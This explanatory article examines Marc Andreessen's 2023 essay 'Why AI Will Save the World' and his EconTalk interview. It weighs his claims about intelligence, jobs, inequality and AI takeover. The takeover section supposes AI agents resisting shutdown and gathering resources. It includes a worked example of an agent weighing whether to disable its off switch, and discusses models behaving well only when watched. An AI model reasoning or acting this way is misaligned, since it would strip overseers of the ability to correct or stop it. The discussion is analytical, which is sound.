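# Marc Andreessen's EconTalk interview on "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023)

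## What was the interview, and what essay was it about?

On 10 July 2023, the podcast EconTalk released an 80-minute conversation between its host, the economist Russ Roberts, and the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. They discussed "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay of nearly 7,000 words that Andreessen had published on 6 June. He argued that artificial intelligence will improve almost everything people care about, that people who fear it will kill everyone misunderstand what kind of thing it is, and that governments should mostly let companies build it as fast as they can. A week before the essay came out, the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a public warning that their technology might cause human extinction.

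As a student at the University of Illinois, Andreessen led the team that developed Mosaic, which Wladawsky-Berger (2023) describes as the first easy-to-use graphical web browser that could run on many kinds of computer. He went on to co-found Netscape, whose browser brought the web to a mass audience in the mid-1990s, and in 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, usually written a16z. He is also known as an essayist. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter, introduced him as "a public intellectual of sorts" and credited him with three seminal essays, the first of them the 2011 article in which Andreessen predicted that software would "eat the world". By the time he recorded *Beyond P(doom)*, a podcast that the Center for Strategic and International Studies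 released in June 2026, he was advising the US President as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

He also had a financial stake in the question. In March 2023 a16z led a $150 million investment in Character.AI, which makes chatbots with invented personalities, at a valuation of $1 billion. In April TechCrunch reported that the firm was among the buyers in a sale of about $300 million of OpenAI shares. In late June Databricks, a data company that a16z had backed since 2013, agreed to pay $1.3 billion for MosaicML, whose software helps businesses train their own AI models. A venture firm earns its returns when young companies like these grow quickly, and licensing rules or a pause on development would have slowed many of them down. This stake doesn't make Andreessen wrong, but it is relevant because he asks in the essay who stands to gain from the opposite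 view.

Roberts has run EconTalk since 2006 and holds posts at Shalem College in Jerusalem and Stanford's Hoover Institution. The economist Tyler Cowen called him "the godfather of economics podcasting" in *Russ Roberts on Life as an Economics Educator* (2019), an interview for Conversations with Tyler. Roberts and Andreessen had already talked on the programme twice, in May 2014 and April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. According to *A Conversation with Marc Andreessen*, a listener's forum post, the 2022 conversation covered how far software had spread through the economy, the "slow" sectors it had barely touched (health care, education, government), and blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin.

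### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Both are large language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text. Developers split an enormous body of writing into short pieces called tokens and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's billions of numerical settings to make the correct tokens a little more likely. The model learns grammar and the facts of chemistry because they improve its predictions, without anyone programming them in. In a further round of training, people compare sample answers and the developers adjust the model towards the ones people preferred, so that it behaves like an assistant.

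Developers choose the data and the training procedure, but they do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, and in 2023 they could work out very little of it by examining the numbers inside the model. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Those who worry most think that a failure of alignment in a system much more capable than people could lead to an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power against the wishes of the people who built them. They see this as the main source of existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

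Until that spring this was a fairly specialised concern. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had been writing about the danger for two decades, argued in TIME that six months was far too little and that governments should shut such training down worldwide. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the risks. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published the warning from the company heads, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Hinton all signed it.

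Politicians had started listening. The White House called in the heads of AI companies on 4 May, and on 16 May Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models. Andreessen said this prompted him to write the essay. He told Thompson that a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, a remark that Shin (2023) reported for Fortune in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*. This motive helps explain why the essay gives the benefits one section near the beginning and spends most of the rest on the fears, the people who hold them, and what governments should do.

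Andreessen followed the essay with a round of interviews. In the first, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), he discussed the essay with a partner at his own firm. The Stratechery interview came next. On 28 June he appeared with a much less friendly interviewer, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris, who had been warning publicly about superhuman AI since 2016. Their conversation, *Debating the Future of AI* (Harris, 2023), covered evolution, the alignment problem, AI in war, regulation and inequality. The EconTalk interview followed twelve days later.

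### What the essay argues

Andreessen opens by defining AI as the use of mathematics and software to teach computers to understand, synthesise and generate knowledge in ways similar to how people do it. He adds that AI is a computer program like any other, which people own and control. That second remark already assumes much of what he later argues, since his opponents dispute whether people will go on controlling AI.

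Andreessen argues that more intelligent people tend to do better in nearly every part of life, and that AI will let everyone increase their own intelligence. He pictures a patient AI tutor for every child and an AI assistant for every scientist, artist and head of government. He expects faster economic growth and new medicines. He also expects wars to cause fewer deaths, because commanders would make better decisions.

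Andreessen argues that people are afraid of AI because they are in a moral panic, a wave of public fear out of proportion to the danger, like those that earlier inventions set off. He divides those who feed the panic into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who expect to profit from the rules that the Baptists demand. He took the terms from the economist Bruce Yandle, who coined them to describe the odd coalitions that form behind regulation.

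Five feared risks take up the middle of the essay, each under its own heading.

1. *Will AI kill us all?* Andreessen calls the idea a category error. AI is mathematics and code, he argues, and unlike an animal it has no evolved drive to survive, so it will not come to want anything, our deaths included.
2. *Will AI ruin our society?* Here he means the fear of hate speech and misinformation. He grants that some content should be off limits, but expects any apparatus for restricting what AI may say to keep growing until a small group decides what everyone else can hear.
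3. *Will AI take all our jobs?* He says no, and blames the lump of labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy holds a fixed amount of work to be shared out. Machines raise productivity, which lowers prices and creates demand for new work.
4. *Will AI lead to crippling inequality?* Again no, because the owners of a technology make the most money by selling it to as many people as possible. He points to Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car and moved on to cheaper models.
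5. *Will AI help bad people do bad things?* To this one he says yes. His remedy is to enforce the laws that already forbid those things, and to use AI for defence as well.

The second item confuses two terms in a way that could mislead a newcomer. Andreessen writes that people who feared extinction used the term "AI safety", and that "AI alignment" recently replaced it among those who worry about offensive or misleading output. This nearly reverses the history. Researchers who feared catastrophe, several of them Yudkowsky's colleagues, brought "alignment" into common use around 2014, and people later applied it to chatbots' behavior. Andreessen still raises a good question about whose values developers will use if they are to align AI with human values. But he is asking who gets to control AI, while the people worried about extinction were asking whether anyone would be able to control it.

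After the five risks, Andreessen turns to the danger he does take seriously. He expects China's government to use AI for authoritarian control of its population, and he fears that China will get ahead of the United States and its allies and spread that model abroad. He therefore thinks speed is the safe course. He proposes that large AI companies be free to build as fast as they can, but without government protection from competitors, and that start-ups and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use, have the same freedom. He also wants governments to work with private firms to strengthen society's defences against misuse, and to use their full power to support Western dominance in AI.

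Andreessen's five answers rest on different kinds of argument. His answers on jobs and inequality apply textbook economics, and readers can test them over time against wages and prices. His answer on extinction depends on a claim about what kind of thing an AI system is. A reader could accept his economic arguments and still think he is wrong about extinction, or the reverse.

### The conversation with Roberts

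By July Roberts had been interviewing people about AI for half a year. EconTalk's episode list shows that he started in January with the author Ian Leslie, who was less troubled by lifelike machines than by people becoming robotic. In March Kevin Kelly, a veteran writer on technology, explained why he was not worried. A week later the neuroscientist Erik Hoel called AI a threat to the human species. Yudkowsky, in an episode released on 8 May, said that once AI becomes smarter than people, everyone on earth will die. Cowen answered the following Monday that the worriers had yet to make a convincing case and were too ready to hand power to the state. In late June the philosopher Jacob Howland worried instead about people having too much leisure.

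So Roberts and his regular listeners had already heard the full argument that AI threatens human extinction, from its best-known advocate, and Cowen's reply to it. As EconTalk summarised it, Cowen's objection was mainly about the burden of proof: the risk is far from certain, and the proposed remedies would reduce freedom. Andreessen goes further in the essay, arguing that the belief in this danger rests on a confusion. If he is right, there is little risk to weigh against the loss of freedom.

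EconTalk's description of the episode, which also appears on the listing for Roberts (2023), *Marc Andreessen on Why AI Will Save the World*, outlines two arguments. The first is that AI could improve the world because the ability to understand, synthesise and generate knowledge leads to better outcomes in every human activity. The essay defines AI by this ability and bases its main argument on it. The second is that people who fear the destruction of humanity are "wildly over-reacting". The listing's topic labels include ChatGPT and the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should be held back until it is shown to be safe.

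One listener, in a forum post titled *Marc Andreessen on Why Artificial Intelligence Will Be Hugely Beneficial*, quoted the line "Intelligence makes everything better" and reported the charge that AI doomsayers meet every criterion for an apocalyptic cult, including advocating violence to prevent the doom they foretell. Yudkowsky had written in TIME that governments should be ready to enforce a worldwide ban by airstrike on a rogue data centre. That would be violence by states under a treaty, which is far from what the word "cult" suggests. Another listener, whose blog post *Weekend Reading / Listening* (2023) covers both the essay and the interview, also mentioned the cult, which he called non-falsifiable, and a complaint that "Greens" had made the world worse, partly by adding to carbon emissions. The complaint fits with a manifesto Andreessen published that October, in which he blamed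 the precautionary principle for holding back civilian nuclear power.

Both listeners agreed with Andreessen, and neither recorded any objections from Roberts, so their notes are better evidence of what they found memorable than of how the exchange went. The essay and Andreessen's other dated interviews are more reliable sources for his arguments, so the rest of this discussion relies on them.

On 7 August, Roberts released another interview on AI, with Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter on the subject and takes the extinction risk seriously. They had recorded it on 27 June, nearly two weeks before the Andreessen episode came out. By then Mowshowitz had read the essay and written about it, but he could not have heard the Andreessen interview.

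## Why does Andreessen expect AI to make life better, and what can be said against it?

Andreessen (2023) argues in *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI will make life better because it now gives everyone a way to add to their own intelligence. He cites a finding from psychology that more intelligent people do better in almost every area of life, and lists eighteen examples, from income and longevity to parenting and conflict resolution. He also argues that people used their intelligence to create science, medicine, music and philosophy, and that without it we would still be subsistence farmers living in mud huts. He concludes that AI should greatly improve everything that intelligence has improved so far.

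Andreessen is right that scores on intelligence tests predict school results, job performance, income and health, though not very closely. In a later talk with Ben Horowitz, which TeamDay's *Marc Andreessen* summarises, he put the correlation at 0.4 for "basically everything". A correlation of 1 would let you predict a person's income exactly from their test score, and at 0 the score would be no help. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in income that go along with differences in intelligence, which here is 16%. Andreessen instead subtracted 0.4 from 1 and said 0.6 was left unexplained, but the correct figure is 84%.

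He was arguing that a superintelligent machine would not automatically end up in charge, but the correlation he cited also matters for the essay's case that AI will make life better. By his own figure, intelligence accounts for less than half of the difference between people who do well and people who do badly. A large enough boost might still do a lot of good. At a correlation of 0.4, someone 15 IQ points above average tends to be 0.4 standard deviations above average in income or health, so a tool that added 45 points might raise those outcomes by more than one standard deviation. That would be true only if intelligence itself causes the better outcomes, and some of the correlation probably comes from things like a healthy childhood, which raises both test scores and income.

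Comparing people with one another is also different from giving them all the same tool. Some of Andreessen's eighteen outcomes are partly competitive. If ten people apply for one job and all use AI to write better applications, still only one gets the job. Health is different, because a patient who understands her diagnosis better doesn't make anyone else sicker. The argument therefore works much better for medicine, learning and science than for occupational status.

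The historical argument avoids this problem because it is about whole societies getting richer. Andreessen says that intelligence raised our standard of living by about 10,000 times over 4,000 years. That is far too high if he means income per person, which economic historians usually estimate has grown something like twentyfold worldwide and perhaps a hundredfold in the richest countries. Even twentyfold is an enormous improvement, but its source matters more than its size. People 4,000 years ago had much the same brains as we do. Since then, we have accumulated knowledge and tools and developed institutions that let strangers trade and cooperate. This arguably helps Andreessen, because AI looks more like an addition to our knowledge and tools than like a rise in everybody's IQ. But it also means the benefits depend on what people and institutions do with AI.

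### Tutors, assistants and generals

Andreessen expects every child to have an infinitely patient and knowledgeable AI tutor that stays with them as they grow up. In Aarthi and Sriram's *Marc Andreessen on AI saving us all*, he extended this to every child "for the next millennium". He also expects adults to have an assistant that serves as coach and therapist, and scientists to have a research partner. He thinks the help leaders get may matter most, since a better decision by a chief executive or a head of government affects everyone under them.

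Andreessen expects artists to work faster and at greater scale. According to Fortune (2023), his examples of people who were hugely productive without AI were Pliny the Elder and Richard Posner, a former federal judge who has written dozens of books. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who published an annotated copy of the essay, objected that Andreessen measures art by its quantity, and asked whether we are really suffering from a shortage of stories, songs and pictures.

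Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested AI tutoring with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). During maths practice, some pupils used an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, and others used a version designed with teachers' input to give hints instead of answers. A control group had only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. All the pupils then sat an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as it.

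So AI helped the pupils solve maths problems while they had it, but it didn't teach them more maths. Today's models are much better than GPT-4, but that alone wouldn't fix the problem, because a more capable chatbot is also better at supplying answers. Somebody has to design a tutor that makes children do the work, and the children have to accept it.

Andreessen also writes that medical chatbots are already more empathetic than human doctors. He links to a news story about a 2023 study by John Ayers and colleagues, who took 195 questions from a Reddit forum and compared doctors' replies there with ChatGPT's. Health professionals, without knowing which replies were ChatGPT's, rated 45% of the chatbot's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, against about 5% of the doctors'. Patients might well be glad of such replies. But the doctors were volunteers answering strangers online, and the study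 did not measure whether anyone got better.

Jacobs thinks Andreessen is cheating when he credits AI with virtues like compassion, since a few pages later he insists that it is only code and wants nothing. Andreessen could fairly reply that the word may describe how the tutor behaves without implying that it feels anything. But people who fear AI can then describe dangerous goals in terms of behaviour too, which weakens his later argument about extinction.

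Andreessen expects AI advisers to reduce deaths in war, because wartime leaders make terrible decisions under pressure and with poor information. Jacobs answered that nations at war usually kill people because they want to, not because they lack information, and that a better adviser would help them do it. Each is probably right about some wars. In support of Andreessen, political scientists commonly argue that some wars start because both governments expect to win, and that better estimates would correct at least one of them. But better estimates wouldn't protect a population that a well-informed government has decided to destroy.

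Outside war, too, intelligence makes people better at getting what they want. Nearly everyone gains when a scientist develops a vaccine, but a fraudster's success harms someone else. Andreessen accepts that AI will help bad people, and his general answer, in the interview with Aarthi and Sriram, is that a great many good people will use it too. That is reasonable where harms and benefits add up person by person, but much less reassuring where one person could do damage that thousands of others can't undo.

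### Jobs

The jobs argument is standard economics and doesn't depend on the psychology. Andreessen says people who expect machines to cause mass unemployment commit the lump of labor fallacy, which is to assume that the amount of work is fixed. When a machine lets a firm make the same goods with less labor, competition pushes the price down. Customers spend the money they save on other things, which creates work for the people who make them.

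Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 chairs a week, which sell for $100 each. A new machine doubles what each worker can make, and the price falls to $50. If the lower price raises sales to 300 chairs a week, the firm needs 150 workers. If people already have nearly all the chairs they want and sales rise only to 140, it needs 70, and 30 workers lose their jobs.

But buyers in the second case spend $7,000 on chairs instead of $10,000. If they spend the other $3,000 on restaurant meals, and restaurants need one worker for every $100 of sales, that creates 30 jobs, as many as the chair firm cut. When chair sales rise to 300 instead, buyers spend an extra $5,000 on chairs, and 50 jobs disappear elsewhere. Either way, the same number of people have work, and everyone has more chairs. In this sense Andreessen is right that the amount of work isn't fixed, but he also promises more jobs. This mechanism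 doesn't produce them unless total spending also rises and more people are available to work.

For the example to work, the price has to fall, or else the savings go to the firm's owners. Buyers also have to spend what they save on something that takes human work, because bidding up the rent on existing flats creates no jobs. And the 30 chair-makers have to be able to get the restaurant jobs, which may pay less or be in another city. Jacobs added that Andreessen never asks whether the new jobs are as satisfying as the old ones.

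Automation first raised and then cut employment in weaving. The economist James Bessen found that machines automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, but the number of weavers grew because people bought much more cloth. Later, once people had enough cloth, further improvements in the machines cut employment. An economist who looked only at the first period could easily have concluded that automation always creates jobs in the industry it enters.

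Andreessen also expects wages to rise, because better tools make workers more productive, and an employer who won't pay for that will lose them to one who will. But employers pay for what one more worker would add, which isn't the same as average output per worker. If AI lets five accountants do the work of ten, average output doubles, but a sixth might add very little. As with chairs, whether wages go up then depends on whether clients want much more accounting.

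### If AI can do the new jobs too

The argument so far assumes that the new work needs people, and Andreessen knows readers will object that AI might replace all human labour. He argues that if machines did every existing job, prices would fall to almost nothing and demand would soar, so entrepreneurs would start new industries and hire "as many people and AI as they could". If AI then took those jobs too, the cycle would repeat, in an upward spiral to a "material utopia".

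The economic argument is weakest where it assumes that new demand will create jobs for people. Earlier automation created jobs because new industries needed work that machines couldn't do. If AI can do the new work as soon as it appears, more demand means more orders for computers, and it is unclear why anyone would hire a person. Someone can believe that human wants are endless, as Andreessen does, and still worry about this. The worry may be mistaken, but it doesn't rest on the lump of labor fallacy, the idea that there is only a fixed amount of work to do.

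The economist Noah Smith set out a better defence in 2024, based on comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, computing power is limited, and its owners will want to use it where it earns the most. Suppose an hour on a computer cluster can either earn $100 designing drugs or do sixty hours of a human bookkeeper's work. Using it for bookkeeping means giving up the $100, so it makes sense to hire a person instead, provided that the person charges less than $100 for the sixty hours, or about $1.67 an hour.

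So people would still have work, but the argument doesn't show that they could live on the pay. If computing power became so plentiful that the cluster's hour earned only $10, the bookkeeper could charge at most 17 cents. Goods would be far cheaper, but land would not be, and electricity might not be either, since the computers would need it too.

Andreessen usually argues that AI won't replace people in this way. In 2026 his firm summarised him as arguing in two interviews, Andreessen and Rogan's *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* and Malice and Andreessen's *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity*, that AI will extend what people can do. Whether it does depends on how capable and how cheap AI becomes, which textbook economics can't tell us.

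### Who gets the money

Andreessen responds to the worry about inequality by arguing that the owners of a technology get richest by selling it to everyone. On The a16z Show, he said that close to 99% of AI's economic value will go to the people who use it. The essay links to a summary of supporting research by the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that American innovators between 1948 and 2001 kept about 2% of the value their innovations created, while nearly all the rest went to consumers.

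That is good evidence that inventions spread, but it doesn't show whether inequality rises or falls. Nordhaus compared innovators with everybody else, which puts a surgeon who can now pay an assistant less in the same group as the assistant. The innovators' two per cent share of an enormous sum can also make a few people extremely rich. Tesla, Andreessen's main example, got its cars to lots of people, but as he points out, it also made Elon Musk the richest man in the world.

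Andreessen was less certain on The Jordan Harbinger Show. He said the smartest people might use AI so well that they leave everyone else behind, or AI might give people with less skill or experience "a superpower they didn't previously have". He thought the early studies favoured the second possibility. In a good example, *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company gradually introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled agents gained most, in both speed and quality, while the best agents got only a little faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

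But a tool that narrows the gap between novices and experts who already have jobs may also lead firms to hire fewer novices. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied the records of ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to workers of the same age in less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations had held steady or grown. The researchers compared workers within the same firms, so a few companies having a bad year can't explain the result, but something else that hit young office workers in particular still could. The study is early evidence that AI may make it hardest for novices to get hired, even though they gain the most from using it at work.

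### What Andreessen told the Federal Reserve

In 2023 Andreessen thought AI might cause the biggest economic boom of all time. By November 2026, when he was co-leading a task force on jobs and productivity for Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, he expected much less. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that he told a conference at the San Francisco Fed on 16 November that AI's economic impact would disappoint both utopians and doomers. He said that technology and media change fast, but that health care, education and housing "are not legally allowed to have rapid change", and that growth might barely increase. He had been saying something similar since at least the spring, as a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) shows.

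This is less of a reversal than it looks, because the essay promised a boom only if governments allowed AI to spread through the economy. Roberts introduced the EconTalk interview with the same condition, "if only we get out of the way". Andreessen still holds that theory but is now more pessimistic that the condition will be met. But his most appealing examples, the tutor and the sympathetic medical chatbot, are in education and health care, two of the sectors where he now expects the least change. People can still use both at home without asking a school or a hospital.

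His remarks on jobs are harder to reconcile. On The a16z Show he called the idea of labour displacement "100% incorrect". At the Fed he said the barriers might be good news because they would stop AI from destroying all the jobs. But if technology never reduces employment, the barriers have no job losses to prevent. Perhaps he was only accepting the pessimists' premise for the sake of argument.

A simple calculation shows how slow sectors could hold back growth. Imagine an economy of 100 workers, 30 in fast-changing industries and 70 in slow ones. If AI lets the fast industries produce what they do now with no workers, and all 30 move into the slow ones, output there rises by 43%, from 70 workers' worth to 100. This gain happens only once. Afterwards the economy can grow only as fast as the slow sectors do, unless people want ever more of what the fast ones make. Economists call this problem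 Baumol's cost disease. In Empiricrafting's *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, Smith blamed it, along with limits on land and energy, for keeping AI from transforming physical production. He also argued that if investors believed 20% annual growth was close, people would be borrowing heavily against their future wealth and interest rates would be soaring. Investors can be wrong, but they had money at stake and did not seem to expect such growth.

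Brown reported that other speakers at the Fed conference already saw large gains. Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, said AI had made its engineers five times more productive. Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe said twice as many new businesses were launching on its platform each week as a year earlier. These start-ups may grow with fewer employees than older firms, so the increase in new companies might not bring a matching increase in jobs.

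Levchin's figure is self-reported by a company, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025 the research group METR had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 real tasks, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each one. The programmers thought afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. AI coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the study is weak evidence of their effect now, but it is still a good reason to prefer measurements to impressions.

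Erik Wexler, who runs Providence, a large nonprofit health system, said that tools for transcribing appointments were saving some of its doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. His was the most awkward testimony for Andreessen, because health care is one of the sectors that supposedly can't change quickly. The doctors could use the time to see more patients, which would raise productivity in a slow sector. If they go home earlier instead, their lives will have improved much as Andreessen promised in 2023, but the growth figures will hardly reflect it.

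## Why does Andreessen think AI will not take over, and does the argument hold?

In his essay, Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill us a category error, the mistake of giving a thing a property that its kind can't have, such as calling a number jealous. If he is right, an AI takeover is impossible, not just unlikely, so there is no risk to estimate and no point in doing research to reduce it.

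The argument Andreessen rejects begins with companies training AI systems to reach goals, because they want systems that can carry out long tasks on their own. Training only strengthens behaviour that scores well. It can't write a goal directly into a system, so the system may end up pursuing something its developers did not intend. If they notice, they will retrain it or switch it off, which would stop it from reaching that goal. Money, computing power and freedom from supervision would all make the goal easier to reach. So if the system understands its situation, it has reason to resist correction and gather resources, almost whatever its goal is. If it is also much more capable than people, it might succeed.

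Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. Yudkowsky insists in EconTalk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI* (2023) that everyone will die, but the argument as stated here supports only the claim that this might happen. Someone could accept the argument and still think Yudkowsky far too confident.

Suppose developers have trained an AI agent to take whatever action gives it the best chance of finishing a task, and there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off before it finishes. If it leaves the switch alone, it has an 80% chance of finishing. Disabling the switch raises that chance to 95% if the operators would catch and stop it 5% of the time, but lowers it to 60% if they would catch and stop it 40% of the time. The agent would therefore disable the switch in the first case and leave it alone in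 the second. An agent whose training gave enough weight to obeying its operators would leave the switch alone in both cases.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a takeover attempt in a similar way in *Joe Carlsmith*, his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He asked what the AI would gain, how likely it would be to succeed, and how good its alternative was. Pursuing a goal therefore doesn't automatically lead to takeover, which depends on what training has produced and what opportunities people leave open.

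### Mathematics and code

Andreessen argues that AI will not take over because it is mathematics and code that people own and control. But owning something doesn't guarantee control of it. Shareholders own a company, for example, and its managers can still defraud them.

Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen earlier in 2023, published a rebuttal soon after the essay came out. He pointed out that the scientists who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want it to melt down. A reader replied that the operators' mistakes had caused the accident. This reply is largely true, although the reactor also had serious design flaws. But it doesn't help Andreessen much, because operators who can destroy a reactor by mistake don't have it fully under control.

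Calling AI "code" is also misleading about how developers make it. If an ordinary program deletes the wrong file, a programmer can look for the faulty line and rewrite it. A language model's behaviour comes from training, so there is no such line to find. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all* (2025) is an interview with Nate Soares, who runs the research institute that Yudkowsky founded. The programme's notes describe AI systems as "grown" rather than "crafted", with drives that emerge from training.

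Still, software gives people kinds of control that they have never had over a dangerous animal. Developers can copy a model, test it in thousands of invented situations, and return to a saved version if the next one behaves badly. This is probably the best support for Andreessen's point about code, and much AI safety work relies on it. These controls only protect people, though, if developers do the testing and the model behaves in the real world as it did in the tests.

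### Does AI have to want anything?

Andreessen relies most on the biological argument that AI wants nothing because it has no evolved drive to survive. He writes that it won't come alive any more than your toaster will. He evidently made the same argument to Roberts, who recorded their episode before speaking to Mowshowitz for EconTalk (2023). In Roberts's summary, AI isn't scary because it didn't evolve as our brains did.

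This argument has some merit. Animals avoid death because those that didn't left fewer descendants. In 2019, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the point more carefully, arguing that the drive to dominate comes from evolution and doesn't automatically accompany intelligence. A machine could therefore be clever without being ambitious, even though clever people are often ambitious.

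But a machine can protect something without being afraid of losing it. A traditional chess program gives each piece a value, such as nine points for a queen and three for a bishop, and looks ahead for the moves that lead to the best position. If a bishop attacks its queen, the program would lose nine points by leaving the queen there, or six if it could take the bishop in return. It loses nothing by moving the queen to safety, so it does that. It will also give up the queen to force checkmate, which shows that it protects the queen only because doing so usually helps it win.

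A chess program can learn the value of a queen without anyone programming it in. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules and played millions of games against itself, while its training procedure reinforced the play that led to wins. It learned to protect its queen because losing the queen tends to lose the game.

A chess program presumably feels nothing, but its behaviour is goal-directed, meaning that it reliably brings about a particular outcome. If you block its attack on one side of the board, it looks for another way to win. A toaster's behaviour is barely goal-directed, if at all, and it heats up just the same with no bread in it. Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster assumes that AI is similar in this respect, but by 2023 some AI systems clearly were not.

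However, the chess example doesn't prove the takeover argument. No chess program, however strong, has resisted being switched off, because its off switch isn't part of the game. To resist shutdown, a system would need some representation of itself and its operators, actions that could affect them, and a goal that reached beyond the game. Most chatbots in June 2023 could do little except answer users. A language model that works as an agent can also send messages and run programs, and its training text includes a great deal about how companies train and shut down AI.

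Andreessen's reply works well against the takeover story in the films he mentions, where the machine comes to life and turns against us, but not against a system that pursues the wrong goal and removes people who get in the way. Harris explained the difference in a 2016 talk by saying that we don't hate ants, but we destroy them without hesitation when we want to put up a building. Harris still held that view when he debated evolution and the alignment problem with Andreessen in June 2023.

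Mowshowitz worried most that people could lose control of the future gradually, without any AI system planning to take it from them. He told Roberts that AI systems would eventually do most things better than people and would work more efficiently without human involvement. Companies that left decisions to AI would then outcompete those that didn't.

He also thought Andreessen's argument about evolution failed to address how a trained AI system would likely behave. People will copy the AI systems that perform well and drop the others, so selection will still apply, and systems that are good at gathering resources or getting themselves copied will become more common. Developers also give AI explicit goals, and a system has to survive to achieve them.

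One could defend Andreessen by comparing this kind of selection to dog breeding. Wild animals compete for survival, but breeders choose which dogs have puppies, and they have produced animals that mostly do as they are told. AI companies likewise choose which models to keep. But breeders and companies can only select for behaviour they see. If some models behave well only when people are watching, selection may favour those that are best at detecting when they are being watched.

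One reader of Patel's rebuttal thought Andreessen was wrong for a simpler reason, which is that a language model does have a goal because developers train it to make as few errors as possible in predicting text. That isn't quite right, because the training procedure uses the errors to adjust the model, and the model itself need not have the goal of reducing them. Similarly, evolution favoured people who left many descendants, yet people invented contraception. Yudkowsky often uses this example to show that developers can know exactly what they rewarded and still not know what the system will pursue.

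### Interest and capability

Roberts wasn't convinced by the worriers either. He told Mowshowitz that they had to show both "interest and capability", meaning that AI would have some reason to destroy us and the ability to do it. He had heard people compare our future to that of mice, whose welfare we hardly care about. But he said the world is full of mice, perhaps more than it had a century ago.

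Mowshowitz answered that mice survive because we can't get rid of them cheaply without damaging other things we care about. He thought New York would wipe out its rats and mice if it could do so at a reasonable price. This is a good reply about interest, since people can want mice out of their kitchens without hating them. But it also makes capability more important, because we might be safe for a long time if removing us were difficult or took many resources, or if AI systems still needed people to run the power stations.

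Roberts had a more general doubt about AI's capability, which he took from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Much of the knowledge that keeps a society going is scattered among millions of people who couldn't write it down. It comes out only as they act and respond to one another, so no central planner can collect it, however clever. Mowshowitz agreed about human planners. But he expected there to be many AI systems that, like people, wouldn't need a central plan, with each managing its own small part of the world using more information than a person could.

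Roberts's point is strongest against the idea of a single machine that works everything out in advance and takes over in an afternoon, but it is weaker against the gradual loss of control through markets that Mowshowitz feared.

Other readers defended Andreessen by denying that AI would ever become capable enough to take over. Patel had called AI potentially more powerful than any human, and one reader objected that the essay only promises that AI will add to human intelligence. Another said that AI programs were statistical models, and that imagining one getting out of control didn't make it possible. He wrote that governments don't regulate lasers for fear that somebody will build one that burns through the earth's core.

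This was a better argument than the one about toasters, because evidence could settle it. In 2023 nobody had shown that language models could carry out long plans in the real world. By April 2026 Andreessen was discussing "breakthroughs in reasoning, coding agents, and self-improvement", according to a16z's account of a podcast he had recorded. An argument that depends on AI staying weak now looks much worse, though this doesn't show that AI could defeat humanity.

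Some of the critics were as keen on AI as Andreessen was. *Why AI may not save the world*, by a private equity investor who was "MASSIVELY bullish" on the technology, still called his understanding of the risks basic. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, by another venture investor, suggested that his sentence about AI not being alive could win a prize for packing in questionable assumptions. Mowshowitz told Roberts that it was perfectly reasonable to say AI might not wipe us out, but he objected to the claim that it couldn't possibly do so.

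### Can anyone test the danger?

Andreessen also says the fear of takeover isn't scientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how we would know we were getting into a danger zone. This objection doesn't depend on his comparison of AI to a toaster, and it is harder to answer.

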